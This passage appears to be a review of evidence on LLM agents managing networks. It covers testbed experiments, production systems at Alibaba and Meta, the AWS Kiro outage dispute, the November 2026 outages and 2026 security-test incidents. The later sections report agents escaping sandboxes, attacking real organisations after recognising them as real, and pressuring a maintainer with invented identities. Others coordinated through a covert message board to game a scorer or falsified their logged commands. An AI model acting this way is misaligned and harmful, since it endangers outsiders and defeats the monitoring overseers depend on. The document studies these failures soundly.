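E4 and E4b had similar throughput but behaved very differently. Each made decisions in 240 windows.

| Event | E4 | E4b |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the limits | 124 | 32 |
| Oscillations | 80 | 0 |
| Fallbacks | 50 | 0 |

Moreira and colleagues count an oscillation whenever the limits go from x to y and straight back to x within one phase. Suppose the LLM chooses these limits for Bronze in successive windows, while the other slices keep theirs:

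100 → 80 → 100 → 80

Every choice is valid, because Gold keeps its 200 and the total, either 800 or 780, is within the budget. But the sequence contains two oscillations, from 100 to 80 and back to 100, and from 80 to 100 and back to 80. A validator that checks each choice separately would accept them all.

E4b removes every option that would raise the overloaded class during a phase. After the first reduction to 80, the next list contains only 80 and lower values, so a possible sequence is

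100 → 80 → 80 → 60

The filter guarantees that rₜ₊₁ ≤ rₜ, where rₜ is the limit in window t. An oscillation from x to a different value y and back to x would need both y ≤ x and x ≤ y, which is impossible. With the other limits fixed, no choice by the model can therefore produce an oscillation. A program that chose at random from the filtered list would also score 0, so the improvement from 80 to 0 is not evidence of better judgement by the LLM.

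Because of the filter, if Bronze's overload ended halfway through phase B, the controller couldn't raise its limit again until the next phase. This matters little in an experiment with a fixed schedule, but it could be a problem on a real network, where demand isn't divided into labelled phases.

The fallbacks had a different cause. E4 requires the LLM to name an option and to declare whether it is keeping or changing the limits. The validator rejected responses in which these two answers contradicted each other, which happened mostly during recovery. E4b ignores the declaration and compares the chosen limits with the current ones, so this contradiction can no longer cause a fallback. Many of E4's 50 fallbacks therefore reflect a badly designed answer format more than poor decisions about rates.

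### Slow decisions and announced phases

The LLM in E4b took a median of 2.72 seconds to answer, and 95 per cent of its answers came within 3.53 seconds. The median time between decisions was 44.4 seconds. The 10-second traffic window and the model's answer leave more than 30 seconds of that for collecting measurements, applying changes and other work, so a faster model would barely shorten the cycle.

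Moreira and colleagues don't report whether traffic continued between the windows. If it stopped while the model was choosing, the experiment would have the same weakness as a simulator that stops its clock. They also don't report the time from the start of an overload to the first new limit, which is what an operator would most want to know.

The controller also didn't have to recognise the overload itself, because the experimental schedule supplied the phase and thus the class to restrict. The LLM only chose how far to reduce a limit, and its choices weren't compared with those of a simple selector given the same options. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and propose unannounced traffic changes and such a selector as future work.

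### A radio assistant that asks for approval

Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to make a diagnosis on real radio equipment in *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*. O-RAN, or open radio access network, lets software from different suppliers control parts of a mobile network through standard interfaces. The testbed has two indoor base stations, and a robot dog with a 5G camera walks between them.

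A handover moves a device's connection from one base station to another. The neighbouring signal normally has to be stronger than the current one by a set offset plus a set safety margin, called hysteresis, and stay stronger for a set time. The experimenters deliberately configured these rules badly, so the robot's connection kept jumping back and forth and its video stuttered.

The agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, noticed the repeated handovers, read the logs and inspected the settings. When the operator asked for new values, it proposed raising both the offset and the hysteresis from 2 to 4 decibels and the waiting time from 100 to 320 milliseconds. The neighbour's signal would then have to be 8 decibels stronger instead of 4, and stay that strong for more than three times as long, before a handover. The operator approved, and separate software changed the settings on both base stations.

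Ngo and colleagues made one run without the assistant and one with it. The video's frame rate fluctuated from about second 25 to second 60 in the first run and was visibly steadier in the second. They show this only in a plot and give no averages.

The printed record leaves some doubt about what the agent diagnosed and changed. The agent blamed signal differences of less than 1 decibel, but the old settings should normally have required a difference of 4 decibels. A screenshot of the completed update shows an offset of 6, a hysteresis of 4 and a waiting time of 3, which don't match the values in the dialogue. The screenshot's values may be codes for other units or come from another conversation, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

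The comparison shows that repairing a bad setting is better than leaving it in place. A script that raised the thresholds after several rapid handovers might have done as well. The experiment also does not test human approval as a safeguard, because the operator never had to recognise a harmful proposal.

### AgentOptics

AgentOptics works with optical equipment, which sends data through fibre as light. In *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), who are a different group from the one that built NIKA, gave LLMs 64 tools for eight devices. Each tool performs a defined operation, such as setting an amplifier's gain, and can reject values outside the device's limits.

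The benchmark has 410 tasks, which the researchers made from 30 templates by rewording requests, adding irrelevant remarks or introducing errors. A task counts as successful if the equipment behaves as expected. The four commercial models succeeded in 98.8 per cent of tasks on average, and five models running on the laboratory's own server averaged 65.4 per cent, ranging from 7.1 to 84.4 per cent.

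The researchers also tested LLMs that write a program to control the equipment instead of calling tools. The table shows success rates by the number of actions in the request.

| Method and model | One action | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Tools, Gemma-4-12B | 87.5% | 98.0% | 58.0% |
| Written code, fine-tuned CodeLlama-7b | 71.3% | 55.3% | 8.0% |

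Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse when it had to write code, with success rates of at most 20 per cent in these three groups, even when it received the tools' source code. Since the model and the device functions were the same, the comparison is good evidence that ready-made tools help. However, the code-writing model apparently had only one attempt at each program, whereas a tool-using agent could respond to results along the way. Many programs failed because of small mistakes, such as a wrong function name, that a second attempt might have fixed.

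The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can translate a request into the right operation. A user who asks for a start wavelength of 1,545 nanometres, for example, has already made the decision. The tasks with errors require more judgement, because the agent has to notice that a value is missing or unreasonable. The commercial models handled 76.7 to 93.3 per cent of these correctly, but the three Gemma models only 16.7 to 46.7 per cent. The high overall averages partly hide this weakness, since only 30 of the 410 tasks contain such errors.

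In a separate demonstration, the agent had to find a suitable power for a new channel on a link with 20 kilometres of fibre in the laboratory and 27 kilometres in the field. The user set a permitted range and told the agent not to disturb existing channels. The agent started at the requested −10 decibel-milliwatts, chose to raise the power in steps of 2 decibels, and stopped when the received power reached its limit. The error rate fell as the power rose. The agent made a real decision based on feedback, but a short program could follow the same procedure, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two.

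In another demonstration, the system corrected the polarisation of light (the direction in which its waves vibrate) after someone disturbed the fibre. It came within 0.5 degrees of the target after 12 adjustments, averaging 0.23 seconds each. A conventional optimisation program made these adjustments, while the LLM supplied the target and arranged the steps before and after.

### Following commands on a 5G network

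The same distinction between carrying out a command and making a decision matters for *MX-AI* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues, 2025). *MX-AI* connected a group of LLM agents to a working 5G testbed with an indoor base station, a core network and three test devices. The paper calls the testbed "live", but the testbed carried recorded traffic patterns and no ordinary users' data.

The researchers gave the agents 40 questions about the state of the network and 10 commands to change it. One command was to set a slice's guaranteed and maximum rates to 10 megabits per second. With GPT-4.1, the answers scored 4.1 out of 5 on average, all 10 commands succeeded, and a request took 8.8 seconds from start to finish.

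Five other models also carried out every command. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, took only 1.3 seconds but scored 1.9 out of 5 on the questions. A model that describes the network so poorly can still follow explicit commands, so perfect accuracy on this test is weak evidence that an agent would know which change to make. The test also had only ten commands, and an agent that failed one command in ten on average would still complete all of them about 35 per cent of the time.

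Chatzistefanidis and colleagues found that answer quality depended more on information retrieval and tool design than on model size. This fits the AgentOptics result, where the same model did much better with ready-made tools.

### What the LLM contributes

Most physical experiments show that an integration works, in that the agent receives real measurements and its output leads to a real change. This is useful engineering evidence, but few experiments isolate the value of the LLM's decision, even among those with careful network measurements.

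Wu and colleagues compared a radio controller that chooses how densely to pack data into a radio signal with a standard method, in five runs of five minutes for each scenario. Throughput rose from 308.4 megabits per second with the standard method to 320.7 with the controller, or 4 per cent. In the scenario for highly reliable traffic, the share of data blocks with errors fell from 0.059 to 0.009 per cent.

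The LLM only translates an instruction such as "prioritise reliability" into numerical weights. A separate neural network uses those weights to make the choices within 10 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues found that removing the prediction component made the system worse than the standard method, and that removing its memory reduced the gain. They did not test the system without the LLM, and an operator who entered the weights by hand might have obtained the same results.

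Other work uses a physical testbed without measuring the agent's effect on it. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI Control Plane for 6G Network Slice Orchestration*, connected their system to Ericsson radio equipment and several mobile core networks. Their evaluation reports how smoothly a language model trained and gives examples of its output, but includes no delays or data rates from the resulting slices. In one example, the request lists three core-network functions, but the printed configuration deploys only one. The paper reports no test of the running slice that would show whether this matters.

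*CoSlice* (2026) includes experiments that isolate its LLM coordinator, and it compares its controllers under the same traffic and starting conditions. It sends real data through real protocol software but simulates the radio hardware. The same kind of comparison is practical on a physical testbed. Running another 240 windows of Moreira and colleagues' experiment with a simple selector in place of the LLM would take about three hours at 44.4 seconds per decision.

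## What production networks show about benefits and risks

Some operators of very large networks already use LLMs to handle real incidents. The systems they describe mostly advise engineers or follow fixed procedures, so they are better evidence of faster diagnosis than of safe independent action. Outages show the risks of acting more clearly, although people or conventional programs caused most of the well-documented ones.

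### BiAn at Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud runs 87 data centres and the network that joins them. In a typical week, fixed rules repair 2,377 anomalies, and engineers handle another 202 that the rules can't resolve. An LLM system called BiAn helps the engineers with these. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind NIKA, describe it in *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*.

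BiAn only reads data, so it needs no approval step. It gives the engineers on duty a ranked list of suspect devices with an explanation for each. The engineers check the list, choose a remedy and carry it out.

The monitoring system first picks about six devices, mainly by their number of alerts. Small language models summarise the alerts from 11 monitoring tools for each device, then check for seven kinds of anomaly, such as congestion or a link that keeps going up and down. A larger model gives each device a score, and the scores add up to 1. If one device clearly stands out, BiAn stops. Otherwise it drops the least suspicious devices and scores the rest again, this time using the topology and the order of events.

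Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, BiAn runs this last stage three times and orders the devices by their average rank. Suppose device X scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, while device Y scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Y has the higher average score (0.47 against 0.43), but BiAn puts X at the top because X came first in two of the three runs and so has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67).

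Wang and colleagues tested BiAn on 357 past incidents for which engineers had confirmed the faulty device. BiAn ranked that device first in 95.5 per cent of cases, compared with 86.3 per cent for a program Alibaba already used, which picks the device with the most alerts. BiAn's accuracy fell below 90 per cent in high-risk incidents, because many simultaneous incidents made the alerts harder to interpret.

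The first stage alone scored 87.2 per cent, barely better than counting alerts, so most of the improvement came from later steps. Repeating the first stage on only the most suspicious devices added 5.9 points, and using the topology and the order of events added the remaining 2.4. A conventional program with the same extra information might also have improved on counting alerts, but the accuracy test did not include one. Replacing the main model made little difference, with scores ranging from 93.2 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 95.7 per cent for Llama 3.1.

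The 357 cases are also a small selection from the roughly 15,000 incidents that engineers would have handled in the test's 17 months, at 202 a week. Most of the selected cases seem to have been quick to solve, although Wang and colleagues call them "non-trivial". BiAn scored 95.7 per cent on incidents whose cause took no more than a minute to find, about 92.9 per cent on those that took up to five minutes, and less on the rest. These scores can average 95.5 per cent only if roughly nine in ten incidents, or more, were in the quickest group.

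Alibaba measured the time saved by having some operators investigate incidents with BiAn while others of similar expertise worked without it. Those with BiAn took 20.5 per cent less time on average to find the cause, and 55.2 per cent less in high-risk incidents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between individuals may have affected the comparison. The total length of an incident falls by a smaller percentage, because carrying out the remedy takes another two minutes or so after diagnosis. If diagnosis normally takes five minutes, cutting it by 20.5 per cent reduces the total from seven minutes to about six.

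BiAn's developers first let the LLMs plan their own investigations, but the models often repeated the same actions, failed to stop or accumulated so much text that their performance fell. The developers then imposed the fixed sequence. BiAn is therefore less of an agent than the systems in most of the emulator experiments, and its success is weak evidence of how those systems would perform at Alibaba.

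BiAn also assumes that each incident has a single faulty device, and it doesn't yet handle incidents centred on links. To check its results, an outsider would need Alibaba's alert logs, the incidents left out of the test and a record of when wrong rankings delayed repairs.

### Confucius and NetAssistant

Meta's Confucius is a broader system in which several LLM agents help manage the company's network. It represents each job as a graph of steps with no loops, in which each step waits for the ones it depends on. The agents use the graph to plan and work through Meta's existing management tools. For critical operations, Confucius relies on the company's established validation methods and adds its own checks that updates haven't broken anything that used to work.

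Meta's engineers reported that Confucius had been in operation for two years and had more than 60 applications. Those figures show how widely it was adopted but don't measure the quality of its decisions. The total also combines applications that answer questions about the network with those that change it. Confucius has standard ways for people and the model to interact, but the risk depends on which applications can make changes without a person's approval. To judge that risk, an outsider would need a list of each application's permissions and its rejected and reversed changes.

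NetAssistant (2024) is a conversational copilot for data-centre networks. According to Wang and colleagues, it identifies what kind of diagnosis the user wants and follows a predefined workflow, leaving the investigation to the user or operator. The LLM therefore mainly decides which workflow fits the question. Success can be measured by whether NetAssistant chooses the right workflow and by whether the user then finds the fault sooner. If the workflows cover only common faults, it can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Outsiders would need the operator's incident records to check the second.

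On optical networks, AgentOptics came closer to acting independently when it set the power of a new channel on fibre that was partly in the field. But this one demonstration doesn't show how an agent would handle months of faults on a link that customers depend on.

### How changes go wrong on a live network

An agent that can make changes to a network can turn a small mistake into an outage in several ways. Conventional automation can fail in the same ways.

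A change can affect more of the network than intended. Suppose an agent wants to restart B's port towards D in the four-router network, but writes a command that selects the port by name on every router. If the other routers use the same name, their ports restart too, and the office loses access to its server.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is the best-documented precedent, though no LLM was involved. The company's engineers later explained that, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that joins Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone instead. An audit program should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, then lost contact with the data centres. As designed, they withdrew the routes that other networks used to reach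 them, so computers around the world could no longer find Facebook.

The engineers also couldn't make the repair remotely, because their normal remote access depended on the failed network and many of their internal tools depended on DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, and its services were down for about six hours. An agent would have been cut off in the same way, and if its model ran in a data centre beyond the broken link, it couldn't have diagnosed the fault either.

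Stale information can turn a sound decision into a harmful one. Suppose the link from C to D can carry 1,000 megabits per second and is carrying 500 when the agent reads the counter. The agent proposes to move another 400 onto it, and an engineer approves the change ten minutes later. By then, other users have raised the load to 800, so the change brings it to 1,200, which is more than the link can carry. Human approval makes this failure more likely because it lengthens the time between the measurement and the action.

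Two controllers can also undo each other's work. Suppose an agent moves the office's traffic from B to C because the link between B and D loses packets. A separate program that measures only load then detects that C is busy and B is nearly idle, so it moves the traffic back. The losses return, and the agent moves the traffic again. Each controller responds correctly to what it measures. A single controller caused the oscillations on the FABRIC testbed, and a second one with a different goal could make such oscillations harder to prevent.

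False telemetry misleads an agent even if its reasoning is sound. If a faulty counter on B shows heavy losses, the agent moves traffic off a healthy link and may overload another. Attackers can also falsify telemetry deliberately. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini et al., 2025) showed that manipulated telemetry could mislead LLM-based operations agents into compromising the systems they managed.

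With an LLM, such mistakes are also harder to foresee, because an agent with wide permissions may compose a command that nobody considered.

### Amazon and the Kiro tool

An interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025 may have been a failure of this kind. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool that can act on a user's behalf, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

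Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. According to the company, the event was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 AWS regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the event but has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

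Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Kiro normally requests authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions. This helps reconcile the two accounts. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have done the same damage. But an engineer who knew the service might have looked for a smaller change first, and the newspaper's account suggests that Kiro did not.

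Amazon confirms the interruption, the affected service and the permissions problem. The duration is less certain, because "brief" is hard to reconcile with 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a forum copy of the newspaper's article, quotes Amazon as blaming user error "in both instances" and saying that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if a second incident occurred but stayed inside the company.

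The trajectory would settle more of the dispute because it would show what the engineer asked for, what Kiro observed and whether Kiro considered any other action. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether Kiro made a bad decision or a reasonable one based on a bad instruction.

The incident was much smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT and other services offline. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software.

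### The outages of November 2026

Several large outages occurred within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected AI. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found that this was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013. An Associated Press report, WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collects the explanations from the organisations or officials, none of whom blamed an AI agent.

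| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A malfunction in its communications network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, with security patches |

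Microsoft has given the most complete explanation. The affected gateway servers pass traffic to its online services, including email and Teams. In July, the company began updating these servers with a fix that contained a bug. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the bug made servers unresponsive under certain loads and was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests, which had focused on weaker machines, missed the bug.

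About 15 hours before the outage, a normal backup procedure moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also serves email. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for another reason. When traffic in the United States peaked, servers began to fail, and the traffic-management software sent their users to the remaining servers, which then became overloaded too. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding.

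An example shows why the failure spread. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60 per cent of capacity. If 14 go out of service, the others have to run at 70 per cent. If another 30 fail, the last 56 would have to run at 107 per cent, so they fail too. Moving users away from a broken server is the right response when one server fails, but here it spread the overload.

Rollback didn't solve the problem quickly either. The faulty change was more than three months old, so Microsoft's usual methods of reversing an update were too slow, and engineers had to build a new update that restored the old code. This matters to operators who plan to let agents act because the agents' changes can be reversed, since an agent's mistake may also stay hidden until the network is busy.

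Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools in its incident report, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). This is the company's own finding, but the report also gives a detailed causal chain that explains the outage without involving an AI agent.

The cause of the FAA's outage is partly disputed. A contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, this work appeared to trigger problems at a second site in Texas, where the equipment was about three weeks old. Routers flooded the network with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This made older equipment unstable and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route control centres. The agency halted departures for nearly five hours. The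 network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites.

Officials agree about the flood but not about its cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the day after that it could have been user error, an installer's error or a faulty router, according to The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Tech Outages* reports that the FAA later blamed a faulty router. But the router manufacturer's parent company said that, on current information, the device "did not fail or act improperly", according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Ground Stop*. Human error would have a precedent, because in 2009 a technician from the same contractor misconfigured a router during a move to fibre and disrupted 129 air-traffic facilities.

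The suggestion that AI caused the FAA's outage is speculation. It arose partly because the agency had announced that week that it would use SMART, an AI system for managing air traffic, at all 22 centres. Duffy replied that SMART "is not even plugged in", according to Common Dreams' *'Duffy Lied'* (2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the announcement, but confusion about whether SMART was running isn't evidence that it flooded the routers. The head of the FAA also said there was no evidence of AI-related issues, according to Michigan Public's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026).

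Some air-traffic controllers doubted the official account because they thought such maintenance happened at night. The FAA says it does this work at night at major facilities but usually during the day at remote sites, so the timing gives little reason to suspect another cause.

A more plausible theory is that AI contributed indirectly. AI tools now find software vulnerabilities so quickly that organisations may be installing patches with too little testing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave this explanation for the NSA's outage. He said that after an October alert about the programming language PHP, some patched systems did "not come back up". Senator Mark Warner suspects a similar cause for outages more widely.

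The theory that rushed patches caused the outages fits the NSA's outage much better than the two largest ones. Microsoft introduced its faulty fix in July and spread it over several weeks, and the FAA's contractor was replacing an old telephone line. Counts of complaints can't show whether rushed patches caused the other outages. UA.News' *Downdetector logs 6.4 million US outage reports in a week* reports that the research director at Downdetector's parent company made this point about the site's own figures. Even if rushed patches did cause several outages, the problem would be people working under pressure from AI's discoveries, not agents making decisions on networks.

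### Why there is no failure rate

These cases can't show how often agents cause outages. A failure rate is the number of harmful actions divided by the total number of actions, and operators publish neither figure in full. Two outages in a year would mean that one in 500 actions was harmful if agents took 1,000 actions, but only one in 500,000 if they took a million.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but a useful comparison would need the number of changes made with and without them, on systems of similar importance. If engineers gave agents mainly simple jobs, an equal failure rate would be a bad result for the agents.

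The public record also leaves out near misses. If agents propose 100 harmful commands and engineers refuse 99 of them, the public sees at most one outage. Researchers could learn much more from the 99 refused commands about the agents' judgement and what might happen if the operator removed the approval step.

Publication is also selective. Operators write papers about systems that worked well enough to keep, and newspapers hear about failures that were large or embarrassing enough for insiders to discuss. Even with complete records, people would have to agree on what counts as an agent's failure. The Financial Times' sources would count the Kiro incident as one, but Amazon would record it as an access-control error.

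## Security test runs that reached outside systems

Full trajectories are available for several incidents in 2026, unlike for the Kiro dispute. In each incident, testers asked an agent to attack an imitation network, and the agent went on to attack real people or organisations.

### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is an emulation of an organisation's network, including its computers, accounts and servers, which an agent attacks or defends. A capture-the-flag challenge is a smaller test in which the agent must retrieve a piece of secret data (the flag) hidden on a machine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation. Real attacks link dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts days or weeks.

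AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and was the second model to do so after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. This version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, an imitation industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

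Small differences in reliability per step can have a large effect over 32 steps. If every step succeeded independently with the same probability p, an agent would complete the range with probability p³². A p of 0.95 gives 0.19 and a p of 0.984 gives 0.60, so a difference of about three percentage points per step would be enough to explain the gap between 2 and 6 successes in 10. In practice, steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry them. Two equally good models could also differ by four successes in ten attempts by chance.

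Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the ranges as testing whether an agent can sustain a long intrusion once it has a foothold in the network. The results don't show how well the same model would defend a network, whether it would attack one without being asked, or whether it would stay inside the range. The last question became more urgent than the others in July.

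Three organisations have published detailed accounts of agents that didn't stay inside. Their tests had different boundaries.

| Tester | Planned internet access | Actual internet access |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open | Open |
| Anthropic | None | Open by mistake |
| OpenAI | None, apart from a service that supplied software | Agents broke through |

### AISI's open connection

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on an existing range and a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block misuse. It hadn't told the agents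 to keep away from outsiders.

In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

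The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding such monitoring, along with finer controls on internet access and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left there.

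The software developer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the disabled filters. He is right that no technical barrier prevented it. AISI replies in effect that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and was too slow to reconsider. The developers may not have understood the arrangement either. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson describing "ambiguities" in how each side expected the internet-enabled tests to run.

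AISI has only partly explained the cause. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. That would encourage it to look elsewhere, but agents also did so when the instructions were correct. AISI can't yet say when an agent understood that its targets were real.

### Anthropic's open path

Anthropic began searching its old records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that compromised three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag challenges in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that the network was a simulation with no internet access,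 but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords or keys and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

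Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026.

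The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was unrelated to the challenge.

None of the affected organisations had detected the activity. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations the day its review found the first signs, and is expanding its monitoring and checks on suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training.

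The review had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in additional transcripts from tests with internet access while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the method works, but an outside check would be more convincing, especially since Claude did the reviewing.

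Such a check is now easier. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

Anthropic considers the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The open connection explains how Claude reached real companies, but it doesn't explain as well why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising one. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, since the newest of the three was the one that stopped. But the models faced different scenarios and clues, so it's unclear whether the model or the situation accounts for the difference.

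### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had planned a stricter boundary than AISI, but its agents broke through it. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and most had no permitted way to contact other agents. They could fetch software through an internet-connected package service called Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used the service as a message board.

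In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and return a flag. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks are 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack.

Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

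The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online, though it also describes the agents' interest in the scorer. The agents were pursuing a score under either explanation, but the motive affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that already has its flag.

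The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used one cloud company's customer application and another company's user account as staging posts, and took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Hugging Face detected the attack first and announced on 16 July that it had contained it. It knew the attacker was an autonomous agent, but not whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems started an investigation, which connected the two events a day later.

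OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run in which agents used the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity made the service crash. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up another board. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood the significance of the first one, so part of the failure was in how OpenAI passed on warnings, which a stronger sandbox would not fix.

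OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, locked away the research model mainly responsible and cut the sandboxes off from the package service. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning in all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it refined its monitoring methods for the investigation.

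Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the trajectories evaluated, so the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The changes were small, but they weaken the assumption that a trajectory shows what an agent did.

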